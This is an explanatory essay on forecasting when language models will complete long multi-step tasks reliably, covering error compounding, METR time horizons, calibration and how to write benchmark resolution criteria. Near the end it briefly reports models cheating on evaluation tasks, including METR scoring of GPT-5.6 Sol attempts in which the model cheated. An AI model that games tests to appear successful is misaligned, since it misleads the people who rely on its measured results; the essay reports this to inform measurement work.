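# Forecasting when language models will reason reliably over many steps, and dividing probability among rival scenarios

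## What is being forecast, and what a probability forecast says

A language model is a computer program that produces text. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now write software, solve mathematical problems and do parts of scientific research. Much of that work takes many steps, and models that handle each step well still fail on long tasks. People who plan research, investment or regulation around these models want to know when the models will stop failing. Nobody can be sure of the date, so a useful forecast assigns probabilities to the coming year, the year after, and later or never. Making or judging such a forecast requires knowing roughly how the models work, how researchers measure them, and what a forecaster commits to by stating a probability.

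### Reasoning in written steps

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the token that really came next more probable. To answer a question, the trained model produces one token, adds it to the text, and computes the next token from the longer text. Further training turns this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

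A school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils, keeps 20 pencils in a cupboard and shares the rest equally among 4 classes. How many does each class get? The boxes hold 14 × 12 = 168 pencils, 168 − 20 = 148 remain, and 148 ÷ 4 = 37. If the multiplication comes out as 164 instead, the subtraction gives 144 and the division gives 36. That answer is wrong, even though it looks sensible and both later steps are correct arithmetic.

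Multi-step reasoning means solving a task like this, whose answer depends on a chain of intermediate steps. A wrong step can spoil the result, though a solver who rechecks the multiplication may catch the slip. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) splits such work into planning, or deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution, or carrying them out. The slip with the pencils is a failure of execution, while forgetting about the cupboard would have been a failure of planning. A model could overcome one weakness well before the other.

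A model can answer the pencil problem straight away, or it can write out the three lines of working first. The working helps because the model computes each new token from all the text so far, including what it has already written. Once it has written 168, it can start the subtraction from that number. Sinha and colleagues measured the difference with a task in which the model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99, and has to look up a series of the words and add up their numbers. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer without written working. Its counterpart DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, completed more than 100 steps.

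R1 is one of the "reasoning models" that followed OpenAI's o1. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and released it in full that December, which is the date Lee (2026) gives for the company's first reasoning model in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Developers train such models with an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts the same problem many times, writing out its working each time. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the kind of working that led to right answers more likely. Nobody has to write example solutions, and the model can learn habits such as redoing a multiplication simply because they raise the share of right answers. Because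 the method needs a checker, it is best suited to mathematics and programming.

### Doing a task once and doing it reliably

Reliability is the share of attempts at a given kind of task that succeed, and it can be low even when a model is capable of the task. A model that a company announces has solved a hard problem can solve it, but may have needed two hundred attempts. If a mathematician has software that verifies proofs, the 199 failures waste only computing time. A firm that lets a model pay its invoices needs nearly every run to be right.

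A model that is reliable on short tasks may still be unreliable on long ones, because small chances of error accumulate over many steps. In another version of their adding task, Sinha and colleagues gave the model one word per turn and required it to reply with only the new total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. These were fairly small models working without written reasoning, so their specific error rates are of little use for a forecast made in late 2026.

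Recent success rates on real work also fall as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents, which are models that use software tools and work through a task on their own. The company estimated that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the estimates had been 23% and 13%. The kind of work mattered at least as much as the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. These are all OpenAI's estimates about its own tasks, but they illustrate why a claim that models are "now reliable" can't be judged unless it specifies the kind of task, its length and the success rate.

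### METR and the time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare models. Once the best models solve nearly all the tasks, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer separate a better model from a worse one.

Saturation is a particular problem for forecasters. The Second Thoughts blog essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that researchers replace each saturated test with a harder one whose scores are not comparable, so forecasters have no long series of scores from which to draw a trend.

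The closest measurements to such a series come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that has tested leading models since 2023. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, private philanthropies provide most of its money, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed grading every task by how long it takes a person with the right expertise, which puts thirty-second and eight-hour tasks on one scale. METR proposed this because agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step.

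A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR reports time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, using the procedure described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task in its suite, which it enlarged to 228 tasks in January (METR, 2026), and fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% time horizon is shorter, because the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

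A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon could not stand in for an experienced employee for two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained, a program marks the results, and the people METR times come to each task without background, as a new hire would. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average, and success rates vary widely between tasks of similar length. In METR's tests, an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew beforehand which group a task belonged to could predict the agent's success far better than by relying on the average.

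METR publishes no time horizons for success rates above 80%. To measure one at 99%, it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But a success rate of 80% means one failure in five, which few people would call reliable. Anyone who forecasts from METR's figures is therefore forecasting a proxy for reliable reasoning. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. That is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation.

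Two more cautions apply to the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks also leave things out, so a forecast about work that a program can mark should not be treated as a forecast about work that takes judgment. METR widened its tests in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that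 the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One of the open-ended tasks asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. METR nonetheless rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, against "clearly below the bar" a year before.

### What a stated probability commits a forecaster to

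A forecaster who gives an event a 70% probability says both that it is more likely to happen than not and how much more likely. She would consider 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. If it does not happen, that alone does not show she was wrong, because she gave that outcome a 30% chance.

Her forecasts can be judged together by their calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Out of 50 unrelated events to which she gave 70%, about 35 should occur, but luck alone could easily produce any count from 29 to 41. So it takes a long record to show that somebody is badly calibrated, and one spectacular hit or miss shows very little. A well-calibrated forecaster can also be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30%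 chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Scoring rules, the formulas that grade forecasts once the outcome is known, give a better score to someone who can tell the wet days from the dry ones.

When the unknown is a number or a date, the forecaster gives a range. She believes a 90% interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value, usually with a 5% chance that the value falls below the range and a 5% chance that it falls above. Over a long record, about one in ten of these intervals should miss the true value. If none do, she is making them too wide.

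Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a real example of a narrower range. In January 2026 she forecast what METR's highest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, meaning she thought the value was as likely to be above 24 hours as below it. She put a 20% chance on a value below about 15 hours and a 20% chance on one above about 40. The range from 15 to 40 hours was therefore a 60% interval, and she saw a 40% chance that the value would fall outside it. By March she thought the forecast was much too low.

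METR also publishes ranges, but they describe how precisely its tests measure a model that already exists. In January 2026, for example, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Someone forecasting next year's figure has the same measurement uncertainty and also does not know what models companies will build.

Some questions have several possible answers, of which only one can turn out true. Take the highest 80% time horizon that METR has published on the day of the forecast, and ask how long it will be until METR publishes one at least 16 times as long, which amounts to four doublings. The answer could be:

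- within one year;
- after more than one year, but within two;
- later than that, or never.

This list of periods is exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that exactly one item on it must come true. No date falls into two of the periods, and every possible future falls into one of them, including a future in which METR shuts down.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives the three answers 30%, 30% and 40%. She can picture 100 equally likely futures and sort them into piles of 30, 30 and 40. Each future goes into exactly one pile, so the piles must add up to 100. If she gave each answer 40%, the piles would add up to 120, which is impossible. She would also lose money if she bet at those probabilities. If a ticket on each answer paid a dollar when that answer was right, she would buy all three at 40 cents each, spend $1.20 and get back a dollar. If her probabilities added up to 90%,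 she would sell the three tickets for 90 cents and have to pay out a dollar. Making the probabilities add up to 100% doesn't show whether 30% is a good estimate for the first answer, but it does mean that whenever she raises one number, she has to decide which of the others to lower.

The question about METR's 80% horizon can serve as a running example. The forecaster starts with how errors add up over many steps, since that determines how much a small gain in accuracy lengthens the tasks a model can finish. She then writes the question precisely enough that people who disagree about AI will agree on the answer, estimates a date from the measured trend, and checks how similar forecasts turned out before deciding how wide her range should be. Next, she lists the scenarios, divides the probability among them, and revises it as evidence arrives. Towards the end, she combines her forecast with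 other people's. The forecast can be scored only once the outcome is known.

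## How errors add up over many steps

Suppose a task takes n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and any slip makes the result wrong. If a slip at one step doesn't change the chance of a slip at any other, the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. A model that is 99% accurate per step therefore finishes a 100-step task correctly 37% of the time, rising to 90% if its accuracy per step is 99.9%. To succeed 80% of the time, it must be 99.78% accurate per step (the hundredth root of 0.8), which is about one slip in 450 steps.

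The formula also gives the longest task a model can finish at a chosen success rate s. Sinha and colleagues write this length as ln(s)/ln(p), where ln is the natural logarithm. With 99% accuracy per step, the length is about 69 steps at a 50% success rate and 22 steps at 80%. With 99.5% accuracy, it is about 138 and 44 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length at every success rate. If the formula held for METR's tasks, the running question would therefore be when the models' error rate per step will fall to a sixteenth of today's.

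### Why steady gains can look like a jump

The effect of a small gain in accuracy depends heavily on the length of the task:

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 50 steps | Over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Someone who tests successive models only on 50-step tasks will see almost no successes at 90% accuracy per step, but success more often than not at 99%. On ten-step tasks, the same models improve gradually.

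Researchers have long disagreed about whether the abilities of language models "emerge", meaning that they appear abruptly and unpredictably once models reach a certain size. Some point to benchmarks on which scores stayed near zero for several generations of models and then rose sharply. Others reply that a test which gives credit only for a perfect multi-step answer will produce such a curve even if every step improves smoothly. The formula shows that this can happen, but finding out whether it happened on a particular benchmark requires scoring the individual steps to see whether their accuracy jumped too. Users will notice the jump in either case, because a model that fails 199 times in 200 is useless to them. For a forecaster, a run of near-zero scores on long tasks is weak evidence that models have stopped improving, and a sudden leap is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

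Shrinking gains on short tests can mislead in the same way. To double the length at which a model succeeds half the time from 64 steps to 128, accuracy per step has to rise from 98.9% to 99.5%. Doubling the length again requires an accuracy of only 99.7%. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short benchmarks can give an illusion of slowing progress. Their arithmetic is right, but developers may not be able to keep halving the error rate, and each halving could be harder than the one before.

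### LeCun's argument that long outputs are doomed

Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same arithmetic to argue against language models. Sinha and colleagues cite his slide "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", from a debate at New York University in March 2023, as the source of assumptions like their own. "LLMs" are large language models, and "autoregressive" means they write one token at a time. LeCun argued that every token could take the answer off course and nothing brings it back, so the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. With 99.9% accuracy per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts.

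Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, gives a more formal version. Liao measures how much more likely the right conclusion is than the wrong one, given the model's internal state, and proves that this advantage shrinks exponentially along a single unbroken chain of reasoning. But the proof assumes that every step erases at least a fixed share of the difference between a run that is on track and one that is not. Liao calls this an idealisation and does not derive it, though it is most of what a sceptic would want proved. The proof also assumes that the model does not backtrack or receive outside information. Liao concludes that long reasoning has to be split into shorter segments, with something to stabilise the work between them. A coding agent already does this when it runs its tests after each change and saves the working version.

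LeCun's argument fails if errors cluster. If a model makes 100 errors in 100 runs of 100 steps each, its accuracy per step is 99%. If the errors are independent, about 37 runs have none. If ten runs have ten errors each, the other 90 have none.

The argument that errors compound also fails, or at least becomes much weaker, if models repair their mistakes. A model that makes errors on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of them has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises its success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. Its success rate still declines exponentially with the number of steps, but ten times more slowly. A reliable check on the finished work also helps, because the model can try again after a failure. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts produce at least one correct result about 90% of the time.

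Models do not always manage such repairs. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, on questions that required following several links through a database of facts. When the model picked whichever link looked best at each step, it usually went wrong within the first few choices and rarely recovered. When it first simulated where each choice would lead, it went wrong later and recovered more often. The experiment covers only this one model, which is far behind today's best, but it shows that the procedure a model follows can affect how often it recovers.

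### What happens in long runs of easy steps

Sinha and colleagues' adding task tests the formula directly, because the prompt contains the numbers and the order in which to add them, so the model has nothing to plan. They ran it with versions of Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 that have between 4 and 32 billion parameters. If Qwen3-32B had stayed 99% accurate on each turn, half of its runs would still have been free of mistakes at about turn 69. It actually reached that halfway point before turn 15, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn, so the model must have become less accurate after its nearly perfect first turn. Larger models lasted longer, and this benefit showed no sign of levelling off.

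To find out why accuracy drops, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text alone lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly continues an error-filled record with more errors. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a history without errors but still got worse after a faulty one.

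Self-conditioning, in which a model imitates its own earlier mistakes, cannot explain the first mistake in a run. It makes recovery harder, because a model that has just made a mistake becomes more likely to make another.

Reasoning models largely avoided this problem. With written reasoning, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results instead of likely continuations, and the set-up removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Removing the earlier history also helped models without written reasoning, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

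The researchers then looked for the largest number of additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one uncorrected error in about 9,750 steps, which is hard to reconcile with any low limit on the length of reliable reasoning. But the task is a favourable one, because adding numbers takes no judgment and a model can split a long sum into independent parts. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts do not describe the best models of late 2026.

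### Chained problems and the Apple puzzles

*R-HORIZON* (2025) uses a hard problem as each step. It links existing problems so that a number in the second depends on the answer to the first. If the first answer is 12 and the second problem contained the number 20, the new version replaces 20 with the first answer plus 8. A chain counts as correct only if every answer in it is right. The benchmark covers mathematics, programming and web search, and its developers ran 25 reasoning models on it. For comparison, they multiplied the success rates on the separate problems, which is the pⁿ formula with a different p for each step.

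Most models did much worse than that product. The results below come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. The last column is the single-problem rate raised to the fifth power.

| Model and examination | One problem | Five chained problems | Formula's prediction for five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 24.6% | 51% |
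| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 29.2% | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 69.2% | 72% |

The same Qwen3 model almost matched the formula's predicted rate on the 2024 problems but reached less than half the predicted rate on the 2025 ones. Memorisation may be part of the reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Illusion of Thinking* that people did better on the 2025 examination than on the 2024 one while models did worse, and suspect that the older problems were in the models' training data. A partly memorised problem would make a chain only slightly harder.

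*R-HORIZON* also examined how the chains failed. Models rarely went back to check earlier problems, spent too much of their reasoning on some problems and too little on others, and often stopped before answering them all. Passing a number from one problem to the next caused relatively few errors. A small model, R1-Qwen-7B, initially solved 11.8% of chains of eight problems from the MATH500 benchmark. After reinforcement learning on single problems it solved 8.4%, but after the same training on chains of four it solved 50.6%. At least for that model, much of the shortfall came from what it had been trained on, which developers can change.

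*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other three involve swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and restacking blocks. The reasoning models they tested were OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

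Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed some size. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle did not help.

The pⁿ formula accounts for part of this collapse. A tower of k disks takes at least 2ᵏ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the task and squares the chance of success. With 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, eight disks (255 moves) 8% of the time and ten disks (1,023 moves) almost never. A model that can plan the solution but occasionally makes a wrong move would therefore show a steep fall. Sinha and colleagues interpret the results this way, noting that the models follow the correct plan for many moves before they fail. This interpretation would also explain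 why supplying the plan did not help.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply to Apple, argues that the tests confused reasoning ability with limits on output, and that the marking program could count impossible puzzles as failures. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, according to its human co-author. Both objections have force for the largest puzzles. A 14-disk tower takes 16,383 moves, or about 82,000 tokens at five tokens a move, which is more than the limit. In the river puzzle, a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules, and Apple used a boat for three in every puzzle with more than three pairs.

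Neither objection explains where the failures began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing at eight disks, whose 255 moves fit easily within the limit. It also failed a river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, although it could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. The number of steps cannot explain that difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river puzzles are rare on the web and that the models had seldom seen them in training. The experiment shows that reliability depends on familiarity as well as length, which is a real limitation, but it does not establish a fixed barrier. It tested models from early 2025, and later that year GPT-5 carried out twice as many steps in the adding task as a ten-disk tower requires. A model that can write and run a short program also doesn't need to work through the moves itself.

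### A constant failure rate, and the gap between 50% and 80%

Nobody can count the steps in most of METR's tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) replaced steps with minutes of human working time and proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, with its 50% horizon as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

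The model fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates. If each of three stretches of work has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, or ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32. The 90% and 99% horizons should be about a seventh and a seventieth of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, as METR first estimated, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

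Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to what a constant failure rate predicts, given the noise. Claude Opus 4.5 fits that prediction much worse. On the original suite of tasks, METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, and it would have failed about one in sixteen 27-minute tasks instead of the one in five on METR's curve.

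This matters for the running question, which is about the 80% horizon. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon grew by a factor of 1.8. A forecaster who estimated the 80% horizon by multiplying the 50% figures by 0.32 would have concluded that it had doubled more than twice, when it had not quite doubled once.

The failure rate may fall as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that has got through the early stages has understood the task. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate for this reason. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, whose parameter k is 1 when the failure rate is constant and below 1 when it falls. Hamilton's estimates of k for the models clustered around 0.6. A k of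 0.6 implies that a model's 80% horizon is 0.15 times its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, that gives an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, still well above METR's estimate of 27 minutes. Ord had expected this model to have an unusually low k, and was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate was similar to the others.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the failure rate stayed constant within each task. Suppose that a model almost never fails on half of the tasks and has a half-life of 37 minutes on the other half. Its overall success rate is then 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, exactly METR's estimates. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this explanation works for any curve of the type METR fits whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Such a curve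 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. In Zhao's fits to METR's newer suite, nine of the ten leading models meet this condition.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. If the failure rate on each task is constant, an agent should succeed in both of two runs of a 30-minute task as often as it succeeds in one run of a comparable 60-minute task. If the rate falls during a task, double successes should be rarer than single successes on the longer task. Zhao found no model in METR's data with clear signs of a falling rate. For five leading models on the original suite, double successes were more common than a constant rate implies, which suggests that the rate rises within a task or that difficulty grows faster than the time people need. On the newer suite, this result disappeared when Zhao left out tasks whose human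 completion times METR had estimated rather than measured. The study is a preprint by one author, who credits AI assistants with much of the mathematics and drafting. It also relies on assumptions that can't be checked against METR's data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The study gives good reason to doubt that failure rates fall within tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that they rise.

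Some of the gap may also be noise. The original suite had only 14 tasks that METR expected to take a person eight hours or more, so few long tasks helped to locate a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. METR raised that number to 31 in January 2026. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A cut of that size would raise the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 only to 0.12, so the mistake cannot account for most of the gap.

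A forecaster can answer the running question without settling which explanation is right, because she can use METR's published 80% horizons instead of converting the 50% ones. She can't avoid converting if she wants to forecast 99% reliability. According to Ord, Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the measured results about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's.

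## Writing a question that has a definite answer

Two people who agree about how errors add up could still argue in 2028 over whether language models reason reliably. One might point to a model that had finished a week-long programming job, the other to a model that had booked the wrong flight. Forecasters try to prevent such disputes by writing resolution criteria before anyone knows the outcome. These are the rules for deciding which answer was correct. They are good enough if two strangers with opposite views of AI would reach the same answer by applying them.

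### The tasks and the success rate

The answer can depend entirely on which tasks are chosen. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart of 80% time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time, rises to 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. For the AI companies' own research work, Naam puts the figure at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. So the answer to "Can a model complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time?" was yes on METR's tasks and no on OpenAI's.

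A question that names a benchmark and runs for years should say whether corrections to the benchmark's tasks count, because the tasks may contain mistakes. τ-bench tests agents on customer service, such as changing an airline booking, and 24 of its original 50 airline tasks had errors such as wrong answer keys. An agent that did everything right could have failed nearly half of the 50. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) kept only the other 26, on which agents scored significantly higher. In February 2026, OpenAI described similar errors in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. It audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. When METR revised its own suite in January 2026, it changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions or scoring errors,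 or that models could easily pass by cheating.

The required success rate matters just as much. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record with its 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A question about whether the model would be a clear advance would therefore have had a different answer at each success rate.

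A 99% requirement comes closer to what most people mean by "reliable", but checking it takes many trials. A model with a true success rate of 97% has about a 5% chance of completing 100 attempts without a failure. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 99%, testers would need 299 successes in a row on tasks of the same kind and length.

The rules also have to define success on a single task. If a model always gets nine parts of a ten-part job right, it scores 90% with partial credit and zero without it. OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, allows scoring by either full or partial completion. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared its model with a competitor on the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. It also reports that on the main measure of Harvey LAB-AA, a legal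 benchmark, one invented citation reduces the score for a whole assignment to zero. The stricter rule is better for multi-step reasoning because a wrong step can spoil the result.

### Success on every attempt

Testers can also run each task several times and count it only if the model succeeds every time. Researchers call the share of tasks that pass this test pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass@k is the share on which at least one of the k attempts succeeds. Two agents could both succeed on 60% of single attempts in different ways. Agent A might always succeed on 60 of 100 tasks and always fail on the rest, while agent B has a 60% chance on every task.

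| | Single attempt | At least one success in five (pass@5) | Five successes in five (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Agent A is more useful to a firm that can find out which tasks it handles, and Agent B to someone who can check the results and try again.

OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. Its success rate on single attempts could have been anywhere from 62.5%, if it never got any of the other questions right, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. Anyone asking when models will be "90% accurate" on this test should say whether they mean on single attempts or on all five.

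Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability, in four groups. They use the word more broadly than for a success rate:

- Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same result on repeated attempts, takes similar actions in a similar order, and uses similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The changes are reworded instructions, tool failures, and different data formats. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when the instructions are reworded scores 0.9.
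- Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its actual results, using the same kinds of measures that grade human forecasters.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as issuing an unauthorised refund, and how much harm results.

They applied these to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times on τ-bench and on GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file handling. Accuracy rose substantially. Their overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Models became much better at judging their own chances of success, but still often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on the next.

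That is good evidence for doubting that reliability follows from capability, but it does not show that success rates have stalled. The formula for consistent results averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model that goes from always failing to sometimes succeeding therefore scores as less reliable. The researchers intended this because they wanted to measure reliability separately from capability, but it makes their overall score a poor basis for a question about when models will finish long tasks. Pass^k is better for that question because only successes raise it.

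### Tools, spending and cheating

Several forecasting questions asked how high models would score on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Their writers assumed that models would work without a calculator, as the human competitors did, but at least one version of the question apparently didn't state this rule. A solver with a calculator can often find the answer by trying a thousand candidates. The best score at the end of June 2023 was 69.6%. In August a paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs. The calculator rule could therefore have decided the answer to a question about reaching 80% by the end of that August, though it would have made no difference with a June deadline.

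The software around a model can affect its score even more than a calculator can. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. These results would have settled a question about the first model to pass 90% only if the question allowed the second set-up.

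The question also needs a rule on spending, because a model can usually do better with more reasoning or more attempts. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of the cost per task. But IBTimes UK notes that the comparison used Astra's "xhigh" reasoning setting and Fable's maximum setting. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model did some of the work.

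The scoring of cheating produced the widest disagreement. In June 2026 METR gave the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the figure. The highest value is more than 24 times the lowest. The running question requires only a sixteenfold increase, so a change in scoring could settle such a question without any new model.

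### Who measures, by when, and what happens if they stop

A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result, so an outside measurer is preferable. But METR, one such measurer, warns that it may not have a measurement for some time after a model's release and may skip some models. The question writer should therefore specify whether the deadline applies to the model's release or to the measurement's publication.

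They should also say which number will settle the question. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or nearly four doublings. Two people using opposite ends could differ by as much as the entire range that the running question covers.

METR released its original suite of tasks in March 2025 and replaced it with a larger one in January 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as "nearly saturated", and in November METR added much longer tasks. A question that runs for a year or more will probably outlast the test it is based on.

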